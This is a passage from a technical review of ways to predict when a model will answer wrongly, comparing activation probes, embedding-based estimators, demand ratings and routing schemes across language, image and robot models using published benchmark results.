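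They compared each probe with two baselines that use only the text of the problem. One uses its length, and the other uses its word frequencies, with more weight on words that are rare in other problems. The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether a majority vote of five answers is right (mathematics) or whether any of five programs works (LiveCodeBench).

| Model | Problems | Probe | Word frequencies | Length |
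|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | LiveCodeBench | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | LiveCodeBench | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The probe clearly beat both baselines on mathematics. On programming, the word-frequency baseline did almost as well as the probe or slightly better. Much of the apparent self-knowledge on programming may therefore amount to recognising types of problem.

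The AMC problems also have difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes predicted these ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the models' own success rates with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. Difficulty for students and difficulty for models also differed more with more reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer solutions to problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. The probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the students' ratings did at every level of reasoning.

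### When the model reasons for longer

Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy on MATH from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning makes success harder to predict from activations before the answer. A non-linear probe, a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units, recovered part of the loss and reached 0.76. The researchers suggest that the information is still present, but in a form that a linear probe can no longer use.

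The results for each dataset make this conclusion look weaker. The accuracy figures are for MATH alone, but the AUROCs are averages over three datasets.

| Problems | Linear, low effort | Linear, high effort | Non-linear, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.375 | 0.858 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

On MATH, the linear probe's AUROC didn't fall. About four-fifths of the drop in the average comes from AIME 2025, which has 30 problems. At high effort the model got only two of them wrong, so the AUROC depends entirely on where the probe ranked those two. The whole recovery also comes from AIME, because the non-linear probe did worse than the linear one on MATH and GSM8K.

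Better evidence points to a smaller effect. On the 2,975 AMC test problems, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.793 at low effort to 0.691 at high effort. Its rank correlation with the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40, and non-linear probes made this worse. On MATH, AUROC was 0.74 for the DeepSeek-style reasoning version of Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.84 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Longer reasoning probably makes some failures harder to foresee, but the effect is smaller than the fall from 0.78 to 0.64 suggests, and the case for non-linear probes depends on two AIME problems.

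### Choosing a model for each problem

Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to route problems among five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the DeepSeek-style model and GPT-OSS-20B at each level of effort. Each option has its own probe. The router picks the option with the highest value of:

predicted chance of success − λ × cost

Cost runs from 0 for the cheapest model to 1 for the most expensive. With λ = 0.2, the router picks the cheapest model if it has an 85% chance of success and the most expensive has 95%, because 0.85 is more than 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75. On a harder problem, where the chances are 30% and 80%, it picks the most expensive model. The table gives results on the 5,000 MATH test problems at commercial prices.

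| Strategy | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Perfect foresight | 95.7% | $6.37 |

The router matched the accuracy of the high-effort setting at about 70% lower cost. But using medium effort for every problem saves about as much and is only 0.6 points less accurate than high effort. Compared with medium effort, the router with λ = 0.2 was 0.3 points more accurate and 12% cheaper. This gain is much smaller, and a user would have to choose λ in advance, using other problems.

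Routing helps most when the options differ in accuracy. On the 30 AIME problems, the router matched the best model's 93.3% accuracy at about a third less cost. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone got 94.5% right for $0.43, while the router cost $0.47 to reach the same accuracy.

### Before the answer and after it

A probe can also use activations from the end of the answer, which gives it more information but requires the model to finish answering first. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two positions in Qwen 3.5 4B, a small model. The model answered multiple-choice questions from MedQA (medical exams) and BBH (general reasoning), either directly or after a long chain of reasoning.

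Alkiek and colleagues fitted probes to the original model and to a fine-tuned version. The fine-tuning adjusted a small set of added weights so that the activations at both positions would predict correctness better. It changed the accuracy of the answers by at most 1.7 points. The table gives AUROCs for the probes and for a separate classifier that received only the question text.

| Task | Question text | Before, original | Before, fine-tuned | After, original | After, fine-tuned |
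|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, direct | 0.540 | 0.594 | 0.639 | 0.716 | 0.840 |
| MedQA, reasoning | 0.539 | 0.572 | 0.610 | 0.812 | 0.818 |
| BBH, direct | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.762 | 0.752 | 0.914 |
| BBH, reasoning | 0.805 | 0.828 | 0.855 | 0.852 | 0.928 |

The probe after the answer always did better. The gap was widest on MedQA, where the question's wording gives little sign of whether the model can recall the relevant fact. Fine-tuning helped most when the model answered directly. After a long chain of reasoning on MedQA, the original model's activations were almost as informative as the fine-tuned model's.

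HARISSA can use both probes. It skips a way of answering if the first probe predicts it will fail, and if the second probe gives a finished answer a low score, it tries a slower way or passes the question to a person. On a single device, its average accuracy over three tasks was within one percentage point of that of always reasoning, and it was 2.7 times faster. On MedQA, it got 85.7% right in 33 seconds per question, while always reasoning got 86.2% right in 81 seconds. Passing 8.7% of the MedQA questions to a person removed about a third of the remaining errors.

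On the single device, the best settings did not use the pre-answer probe. A direct answer takes about 10 seconds, so it was better to generate one and check it than to rely on the probe's weak forecast. The forecast was more useful on a server with four model sizes, where it let the system skip the smallest model on most questions. Without it, accuracy on MedQA dropped from 81.8% to 75.5%, and waits grew slightly longer.

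A third option is to probe while the model is still reasoning. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, reports an AUROC of 0.84 on MATH after four tokens of reasoning. Much of this comes from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, since the AUROC was lower within each group, at 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones. After 32 tokens, these figures had risen to 0.84 and 0.76, so the early reasoning added information. Because David cut off answers at 512 tokens, the probe may partly predict whether the model will finish in time.

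In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) had models pause partway through a problem and generate a question about their own work. A probe that combined the activations from before and after the question predicted success better than a probe on either alone. But intervening when the probe predicted failure was as likely to make a correct solution wrong as to fix an incorrect one.

### Cost and access

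| | Built-in head | Probe before the answer | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Control over training | Activations on the input | Activations on the input and answer |
| Changes the base model | Yes | No | No, unless fine-tuned |
| Examples needed | The usual training data | Inputs with graded answers | Inputs with graded answers |
| Computing before an estimate | A normal run of the model | One pass over the input | A complete answer |

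A user who can reach a model only through a service that returns text can't use any of these designs. Anyone with the model's weights can fit a probe, and the regression takes little computing. Producing the graded answers takes most of the computing time. HARISSA's MedQA training set has 10,178 questions. At 81 seconds each, one graphics processor would take more than nine days to answer them all with reasoning, one at a time.

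Running a probe adds almost no computation to running its own model. A router needs activations from every candidate, so each model has to process the prompt even if it never answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues found this overhead minimal compared with generating five answers to short mathematics problems, but it would be larger for long documents with short answers. Retraining the base model changes its activations, so the probe has to be refitted. A built-in head doesn't need this separate step because it is retrained with the model.

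## Building an estimator from another model's features

A developer who can't read a base model's activations can still predict its errors from a different model's description of each input. This takes only a record of which answers the base model got right, so it works even for a commercial language model that returns nothing but text. The description is usually an embedding from a separate pretrained model. The recipe has five steps:

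1. Collect inputs with known answers that the base model did not train on, and record its loss on each.
2. Run every input through the other pretrained model and save the embedding.
3. Fit a regularised linear model or boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees) to predict the loss from the embedding.
4. On a second set of held-out inputs, fit a curve from the estimator's output to the average loss, so that the estimates have the right size.
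5. Test the result on a third set.

For right-or-wrong loss, the linear version is the same logistic regression as a probe, but its input is the embedding instead of the activations. The same embedding can be used for any number of base models. A router choosing among 40 language models needs only one embedding per question, whereas with probes all 40 models would have to process the question.

### Why similar inputs share errors

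Embedding models place similar inputs close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose an image classifier gets 10% of dog photos wrong, and a user submits a photo of a black dog in snow. The developer finds the 50 held-out dog photos whose embeddings are closest to the new photo's. The classifier got 20 of them wrong, so the estimated chance of error is 40%, with a standard error of 7 percentage points. This works if the classifier was trained on few photos of black dogs in snow, because it will then do badly on most such photos, and a general-purpose embedding puts them near each other. A linear model applies the same idea to the whole embedding space by fitting a direction in which errors become more common.

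*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence et al., 2022) used such directions to find out what an image model gets wrong. They embedded held-out images with CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps images and text into one shared space. For each class, they fitted a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds a flat boundary between the images the base model got right and those it got wrong. The direction perpendicular to this boundary runs from easy images to hard ones.

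In one test, the base model learned to tell old faces from young ones using photos in which old men and young women were overrepresented. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those the SVMs flagged as errors.

Because CLIP also embeds text, Jain and colleagues could describe the hard direction in words. They subtracted the embedding of a generic caption, such as "a photo of a person", from that of a more specific one, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache", and measured how well the difference lined up with the hard direction. To check the method, they removed many training images of one class from each of 20 five-class groups, such as beavers from the aquatic mammals. The top caption for hard images named the depleted class in 80% of the groups.

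The base model's own features worked less well than CLIP's. A network that has memorised its training data may represent the few old women it trained on very differently from those in the test set, so the errors no longer form a cluster.

The results on real chest X-rays resemble the hospital example with two scanners. Among X-rays without effusion (fluid around the lungs), 38% were taken from front to back, a usually less clear view that doctors use when a patient is too ill to stand. These images made up 55% of the base model's errors, which works out to an error rate of about 18%, compared with 9% for the standard view. The SVM was not given the view as an input, but 60% of the images it flagged were front-to-back.

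The SVM is better at finding such patterns than at judging a single X-ray. It flagged 28% of the images, but the model was wrong on only 13%, so at least 55% of the flags were false alarms. Each SVM also covers one true class, and the true class of a new image is unknown. To build an error estimator, a developer would have to fit one model per predicted class, or a single model that receives the prediction as a feature.

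### A loss predictor trained in advance

An SVM of this kind needs a record of the base model's errors. To avoid collecting one for every new dataset, Kirchhof and colleagues added a small loss-predicting head to a pretrained vision model in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (2024). They trained the head on the large image collection ImageNet-21k and applied it to other datasets without retraining. The estimates transferred to the new datasets and mostly captured noise in the images themselves.

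That makes sense, because a blurred or badly cropped photo is hard for almost any classifier. But a head trained in advance can't learn that a particular classifier fails on black dogs in snow, since it wasn't trained on that classifier's results. The head is a reasonable starting point when there is no labelled data, and its output can serve as another feature once labels are available.

### Predicting a language model's errors from the question

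Questions with similar text often differ in difficulty. "What is 7 × 8?" and "What is 7,193 × 8,264?" are likely to have similar embeddings, because both ask for a product, but a language model working without tools is much more likely to get the second wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues also note that rewording a prompt can change a language model's result completely, and that success on a hard question doesn't guarantee success on an easier one in the same subject.

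Their benchmark, PredictaBoard, measures how far the recipe gets despite this. They took the results of 41 language models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics. They turned each question into numbers in four ways:

- OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, a modern embedding model
- Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word its own list of numbers
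- FastText, which is similar but also uses parts of words
- counts of short word sequences

For each language model and each kind of embedding, they fitted two logistic regressions with different penalties and one set of boosted trees. This gave 41 × 4 × 3 = 492 pairs of a language model and an estimator.

Most of the estimators performed close to chance on new MMLU-Pro questions. A few reached an AUROC near 0.7 and a Winkler score near 0.15, where a constant prediction scores 0. None of the four embeddings was consistently best. The boosted trees had lower Winkler scores than the logistic regressions, which Pacchiardi and colleagues take as a sign of poor calibration. They used the trees' default settings, so tuning or recalibration might have narrowed the gap.

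An estimator with an AUROC of 0.7 lets a user accept few questions when the error tolerance is low. If the language model has 75% accuracy, about the same as the best one in the study, and the estimator's scores follow two equally wide bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, a user with a 20% error tolerance could accept about 82% of the questions. That falls to 24% at a 10% tolerance and to 3% at 5%. In Pacchiardi and colleagues' data, the best pairs also did well at a 20% tolerance, but the share of questions a user could accept dropped sharply at 10% and was near zero for every pair below 5%.

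They then applied the same estimators, still trained on MMLU-Pro, to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The share of acceptable questions was lower than on MMLU-Pro, and different pairs did best. The estimators weren't the only cause of the drop, since the share also depends on the language model's accuracy, and the three versions of GPT-4o, including the most accurate model on MMLU-Pro, had no BIG-Bench Hard results. But because the ranking changed, a developer can't safely choose an estimator on one test and use it on another.

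### Predicting a new model's errors from 100 answers

When a company releases a new language model, a developer with an estimator for the old one normally has to grade thousands of new answers. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) tried to reduce that number by using the records of earlier models.

They picked about 100 reference questions that the earlier models had already answered, then trained one estimator for all of these models. The estimator's inputs were a description of the question and a list of which reference questions a given model had answered correctly. To use it on a new model, a developer only has to grade that model's answers to the reference questions.

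The best description was often not the embedding itself but the question's cosine similarity to each reference question. If a new model gets most of the arithmetic reference questions wrong, and a new question is close to those, the estimator can predict another mistake. In the simplest version, each reference question adds a term of the form:

weight × similarity to the new question × result (1 if right, 0 if wrong)

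The researchers tested this on two collections. One had 4,285 questions and results for 30 language models from several companies. The other had 37,529 reasoning questions and results for 14 OpenAI models. To make the test hard, they held out all of Anthropic's and Meta's models in the first collection and all versions of GPT-4 in the second.

On new questions from the same mix of tasks, the shared estimator, given 100 of the new model's answers, always did worse than an estimator built for that model from its full record, but usually by a small margin. The full record ran to about 26,000 graded answers in the larger collection. The shared estimator matched or beat two simpler ones in almost every case, one using only the new model's 100 answers and the other using only the earlier models' records. Choosing the reference questions at random worked about as well as choosing them with clustering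 or factor analysis.

The estimators usually did much worse on kinds of task that weren't in their training data, as when an estimator trained on everything except causal reasoning was tested on it. Arithmetic was one of a few exceptions. No method was consistently best, and some AUROCs were below 0.4. Even the estimators with a full record of the model's answers did poorly on several of these tests, so a shortage of answers can't be the main problem. The researchers suggest that language models may be inherently hard to predict, though they acknowledge that better features might help. A newer embedding probably isn't enough, because OpenAI's embeddings did best on the kinds of task used in training but often did worse than Word2Vec on new ones.

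### Rating what a question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* provides evidence that the features were a large part of the problem. Instead of an embedding, its estimator receives ratings of what each question requires. There are 18 scales:

- Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs.
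- Five cover knowledge: natural, applied, formal and social sciences, and everyday facts.
- One measures how unusual the task is, and one how long a competent person would need for it.

Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Each step up is meant to leave about a tenth as many people who could meet the demand. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number gives the chance of getting the question wrong by guessing, which is 75% for a question with four options.

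GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using a written guide with three example tasks for each level. Five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 50 questions per scale and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

For each of 15 language models, the researchers then trained a random forest to predict success from the 19 numbers. They compared it with a random forest that used averaged GloVe embeddings (an older method similar to Word2Vec) and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the question text. The table gives average AUROCs, weighted toward the more accurate language models.

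| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings matched the fine-tuned model, and the crude word embeddings weren't far behind. Their AUROC of 0.805 is well above the best results in PredictaBoard, even though PredictaBoard included a far better embedding. This is probably because the 63 tasks here range from simple date calculations to olympiad mathematics, so an estimator can do well just by recognising the task, while MMLU-Pro is a single test with a more uniform format. The embeddings' AUROC fell to 0.480 on new benchmarks, where there is no familiar task to recognise, which is consistent with this explanation.

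Leaving out whole benchmarks during training can produce an AUROC below 0.5. The estimator predicts too much success if the missing benchmark is harder than the rest, and too little if it is easier. Pooling the results can then give harder questions higher predictions than easier ones. The demand ratings are less affected because a rating of 5 for formal science means the same thing on any benchmark.

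The ratings also gave better calibrated estimates. On new benchmarks, their expected calibration error was 0.037, compared with 0.114 for the embeddings and 0.121 for the fine-tuned model. However, the ranking got worse for some language models. For GPT-4o, the AUROC fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The paper attributes this to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the strongest models and to gaps in the combinations of demands that the training questions cover.

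Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection to such estimators in *Beyond the high score*. Even if every feature has a clear meaning, the weights an estimator learns depend on the tasks in its training data. The estimator can also learn implausible patterns, such as success at low and high demand but failure in between. They favour models that estimate a system's abilities directly and predict a higher chance of success the further an ability exceeds the demand. A random forest has no such constraint, so its predictions for unusual combinations of demands may be unreliable.

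The ratings are also expensive. Rating a single new question takes 18 prompts to GPT-4o, each with step-by-step reasoning, which will often cost more than having the base model answer the question. Using only six of the scales gave comparable results and would cut the cost by about two-thirds. Training the random forest takes only four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. The method makes most sense where mistakes are serious enough to justify the extra prompts, or where one set of ratings can serve many language models.

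### Features that match the failure

Demand ratings do better than embeddings on new benchmarks because they describe difficulty instead of subject matter. Robotics researchers have made a similar comparison between general-purpose features and features trained to detect failure. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) built a monitor that uses a robot's camera images to estimate, during a task, whether the attempt will fail. The base model is the policy, a network that turns images and instructions into movements.

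The monitor uses features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model that is kept frozen. In the simplest version, Liu and colleagues averaged these features over the image and trained a small predictor on the result. In the full version, they added a trainable network between DINOv2 and the predictor to pick out the features relevant to failure. They trained both versions on recordings of successful and failed attempts. The target was 0 throughout a successful attempt and rose steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one, because nobody had marked when things went wrong.

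The main score rewards early warnings. A monitor gets 0.7 for flagging a failing attempt 30% of the way through and 0 for missing it. The score averages the mean of these values over failed attempts with the share of successful attempts that had no false alarm. A monitor that never raises an alarm therefore scores 0.5.

On ten simulated household tasks with the policy OpenVLA, the simple version scored 0.635 and the full version 0.671. The best competing monitor, which used the policy's internal features, scored 0.622. With another policy, π0, a monitor based on internal features scored 0.758 and the full image-based version scored 0.750, so features from outside the base model aren't always better.

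A plot of the features suggests why the extra network helps. DINOv2's features group images mainly by what the task looks like, so successful and failed attempts at the same task lie close together. For example, a cup slipping slightly in the gripper changes little about the scene. In the trained network's features, the late stages of failed attempts from different tasks lie closer to each other. The network can bring out this hard-to-find information only because DINOv2's features already contain some trace of the slip. Training on top of frozen features can't recover information the frozen model has discarded.

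Liu and colleagues got a further gain by adding a second predictor, which also receives the movements the policy is about to make and estimates how risky the scene will look afterwards. This predictor scored 0.683 alone and 0.701 combined with the image-based monitor. Its score dropped to 0.618 when it was given movements from a different attempt at the same task, so it was using the planned movements. These movements are the policy's own output rather than an external feature, but they supply information that a general-purpose image embedding lacks.

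In trials on a real robot, the combined monitor scored highest on stacking plates and picking up cubes. On folding cloth, it scored 0.603, while a monitor using the policy's internal features scored 0.624.

### Deciding whether outside features are worth adding

The most promising external features are facts that the base model never received, such as a patient's history. An embedding of the same input adds no such facts, so its value depends on what the other model learned that the base model didn't. CLIP was trained on a large, varied set of images and can represent differences that a small face classifier confuses. A text embedding model is much less useful for predicting GPT-4o's errors, because GPT-4o probably extracts more from a physics question than the embedding model does. This may partly explain why CLIP revealed clear patterns of failure while most of PredictaBoard's estimators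 performed close to chance.

The number of labels also limits how many features an estimator can reliably use. OpenAI's embedding has 3,072 numbers per question, and a linear model needs a weight for each. *General Scales* uses only 19 numbers per question, so its estimator has far fewer ways to fit chance patterns. A developer with few labels can shorten some embeddings. In *100 instances is all you need*, the first 1,024 numbers of OpenAI's embedding gave about the same results on familiar tasks as the full embedding.

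More labels stop helping once the features limit the estimator's performance. The same researchers compared estimators trained on 3,000 graded answers with ones trained on roughly 20,000. The difference in AUROC was generally small, except on arithmetic test tasks, where the larger set sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. A developer can check for this limit by fitting the estimator to half the labels, then to all of them, and comparing the scores on held-out data. If the full set gives a better score, grading more answers is worthwhile. Otherwise, the money is better spent on different features.

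Before fitting an estimator, a developer can also check whether an embedding suits the task. For each input that the base model got wrong, the developer finds the 20 nearest neighbours and counts how many of those the model also got wrong. If the model is wrong on 10% of all inputs but 40% of these neighbours, the embedding groups errors together, and an estimator can use that grouping to predict them. If the model is wrong on only 11% of the neighbours, the embedding is probably organised around something else, such as the subject of a question or the look of a scene. The developer should then repeat the check within each task, because neighbours from one difficult task will share errors even if the embedding doesn't separate that task's easy questions from its hard ones.

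## Comparing outside estimators with the model's own confidence

Error estimators often beat the base model's own confidence, but many comparisons give the estimator thousands of graded answers and the base model none. For image classifiers, plain confidence is hard to beat even when the estimator has these answers. On most test sets, a language model's internal features predict its errors no better than another model's features do. They have a small advantage on factual questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

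### What a fair comparison holds equal

Suppose a language model states 90% confidence on every question but is right on 95% of history questions and 60% of chemistry questions. An estimator fitted to its graded answers will output a higher risk of error for chemistry. Using the same graded answers to correct the stated confidence for each subject would do the same. If an estimator beats the raw confidence but not the corrected confidence, the comparison shows only that graded answers are useful for estimating error.

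For the same reason, a developer who recalibrates the estimator should also recalibrate the model's confidence, or compare the two by AUROC.

The predictors should also be equally powerful. A fine-tuned language model with 8 billion weights can learn patterns that a logistic regression can't. If it beats a linear probe trained on the base model's activations, the reason may be its size rather than the information it receives.

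It also matters whether the predictors see the base model's answer. A strong language model that can answer 90% of a set of questions correctly can judge at least 90% of the base model's answers correctly by comparing them with its own, without knowing anything else about the base model. If it can't see the base model's answers, it has to predict which questions the base model will get wrong.

### Image classifiers

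The last step of an image classifier, called softmax, turns its raw scores into probabilities, the highest of which is its softmax confidence. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, Jaeger and colleagues (2023) compared softmax confidence with several more elaborate confidence scores, on ordinary images and on several kinds of unfamiliar ones. These scores included ConfidNet, the network that predicts the probability given to the true class. None consistently beat softmax confidence, which needs no extra labels or training.

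Jaeger and colleagues ranked the methods by the area under the error-rate curve. Different methods often rank highest under Traub and colleagues' alternative measure, so the exact order is less certain than it first seemed.

The result may also depend on the task. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, a separate estimator improved more relative to softmax confidence when there were 100 or more classes than when there were ten. A separate estimator can add more for object detectors because they can also put a box in the wrong place, which class confidence doesn't measure well. A developer with an ordinary image classifier should use softmax confidence as the baseline, and can try averaging a few networks before building a separate estimator.

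### Predicting another language model's errors

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's errors on MMLU. Given only the question, Llama3-70B predicted whether it would answer correctly with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted the same for Llama3-70B with 78.2% accuracy. The two were also about equally accurate at predicting Qwen2.5-72B's results. When they were given the answers too, Qwen2.5-72B was better at judging both models. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to its greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 78.3% for Llama3-70B.

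Xiao and colleagues conclude that language models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. But the two predictors' scores of 77.6% and 78.2% are weak evidence for this. Llama3-70B is right on 78.3% of the questions, so a predictor that always output "right" would do about as well as either one. Two predictors that can't beat a constant will look equal even if one has access to better information. An AUROC for each would be more convincing. Xiao and colleagues do report similar patterns in untrained models and other model families.

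Their experiments with graded records give clearer results. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on one base model's record of about 10,000 graded answers and, separately, on the pooled records of eight models. Both kinds of predictor took the question and the full answer as input. The table compares their AUROCs on new MMLU questions with those of an untrained judgement, the probability a language model assigns to "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct.

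| Base model | Untrained judgement | Trained on this model's record | Trained on eight models' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.807 | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.707 | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.584 | – | 0.849 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The shared predictor had received no answers from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B, which were not among the eight models, but it still matched or beat predictors trained on those two models' records. It also outperformed Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to predict its own errors, 0.867 to 0.835.

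The value of an outside estimator depends heavily on the base model. Llama3-70B's judgement of its own answers was only slightly better than guessing. Qwen3-32B judged its own answers nearly as well as the trained predictors did, although it had no graded answers to learn from.

The shared predictor had the advantage of learning from about eight times as many graded answers as each single-record predictor. Much of its success also seems to come from judging whether an answer is right, and less from learning where a particular model fails. In a version whose only other inputs were the question and the chosen option, removing the base model's name lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847, while the equivalent single-record predictor scored 0.810. This distinction doesn't matter to someone who only needs to catch wrong answers, but on questions too hard for the predictor itself, it has to rely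 on the base models' patterns of success and failure.

Training on labels improved calibration. For Llama3.1-8B, the ECE was 0.219 for the untrained judgement, 0.017 for the single-record predictor and 0.023 for the shared one. The shared predictor stayed well calibrated on the two new models, with an ECE of 0.017 for Phi-3-mini and 0.029 for Qwen3-32B.

The predictor trained on MMLU ranked answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, as well as one trained on TriviaQA itself (AUROC 0.896 and 0.895), but it was less well calibrated (ECE 0.105 and 0.023). Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA examples reduced its ECE to 0.031. A developer who moves an estimator to a new dataset may therefore need only a few hundred new labels, if the estimator still ranks answers well there.

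Xiao and colleagues also measured coverage, meaning how many answers a user could accept with a 5% error tolerance. The shared predictor gave 30.0% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own confidence and 10.8% more than a single-record predictor. The second comparison is more useful because Llama3-70B's confidence was unusually easy to beat.

A user who can't fine-tune a predictor can put graded answers into a prompt instead. Giving Qwen3-32B the five most similar graded answers raised its AUROC on Llama3.1-8B's answers from 0.833 to 0.862. The method didn't help Qwen3-8B, and it took about 2.6 seconds per answer, compared with 0.125 seconds for the fine-tuned predictor.

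### When two models fail on the same questions

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that tests like these can hide a model's private information about its own errors, because language models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose models A and B each answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 500 | 100 |
| A wrong | 100 | 300 |

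Models A and B are each right on 600 of 1,000 questions, and they have the same result on 800. Predicting A's results by copying B's is therefore correct 80% of the time, compared with 60% for always predicting "right". This method has an AUROC of 0.79, although it uses no information from inside A. A probe on B's activations can also benefit from this overlap, because a feature that predicts B's success will usually predict A's too. Copying B is wrong on all of the other 200 questions, where information specific to A would make the clearest difference.

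Agreement between two models helps an outside probe only if it is higher than their accuracies alone would produce. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Using one model's record to predict the other's is then 82% accurate, which is worse than the 90% from always predicting "right", and the AUROC is 0.5.

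Ashuach and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. For each model, they fitted linear probes to its own activations at the end of the question, and the same kind of probe to the activations of the other two models and of a similarly sized embedding model. All the probes for a given base model learned from the same labels, and none had access to that model's answer. This design meets the conditions for a fair comparison reasonably well.

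On the full test sets, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its results better than other models' activations did. Gemma-2-9B's were slightly better on factual questions, but they were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' results, so they may simply represent questions better.

The models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes only on the questions where the base model and the outside model had different results. The base model's own activations now did better on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but still had no advantage in mathematics.

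Ashuach and colleagues suggest that factual recall depends on what a particular model has stored, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure, which any model can represent. The pattern across layers is consistent with this explanation. On factual questions, the advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliable about 25% to 40% of the way through the network, and then kept growing.

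They put the factual advantage at about 5%, which is the share of the gap between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect AUROC that the base model's own activations closed, not a gain of five points of AUROC. When they repeated the analysis with the larger Qwen3-32B added, the original three models had an AUROC advantage of 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. The largest, for Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA, closed 6.8% of the gap, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best outside probe and about 0.53 for the probe on Gemma's own activations. Qwen3-32B's advantage was no larger, at 0 to 0.022.

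The private information therefore seems real but weak. The test is also harder on outside probes, because a feature that predicts B's success gives the wrong prediction for A whenever A and B have opposite results. The test is therefore better for detecting private information than for measuring its usefulness.

A user deciding which of one model's answers to accept will see both kinds of question, so the full test sets are the better guide. On those sets, another model's activations worked about as well. Disagreements matter more to someone choosing between two models, because the choice affects accuracy only when one model is right and the other is wrong. An AUROC of 0.53 on those questions would help very little with that choice.

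### What activations add to the model's output

Even if a model's activations contain no private information, they could still improve on the confidence in its output, which is easier to obtain. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much the signal from activation probes overlaps with output confidence in 14 language models. Controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probes' signal on average, and how much remained depended on the model's architecture and training.

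*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states (activations) to an estimator that already combined several signals from the output. On multiple-choice questions, this raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task graded by whether an identifier exists in a fixed database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. Knowing which identifier was involved already gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, which left little room for improvement. All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero, but only one passed the paper's stricter test of being clearly above 0.02.

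*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved accuracy in predicting correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the best prompt-feature baseline, which was within the variation between test folds. The paper contrasts correctness with the choice to refuse or make something up, which a model's late activations must encode because they produce it. Correctness also depends on the outside world, and the model need not represent whether its answer is correct at all.

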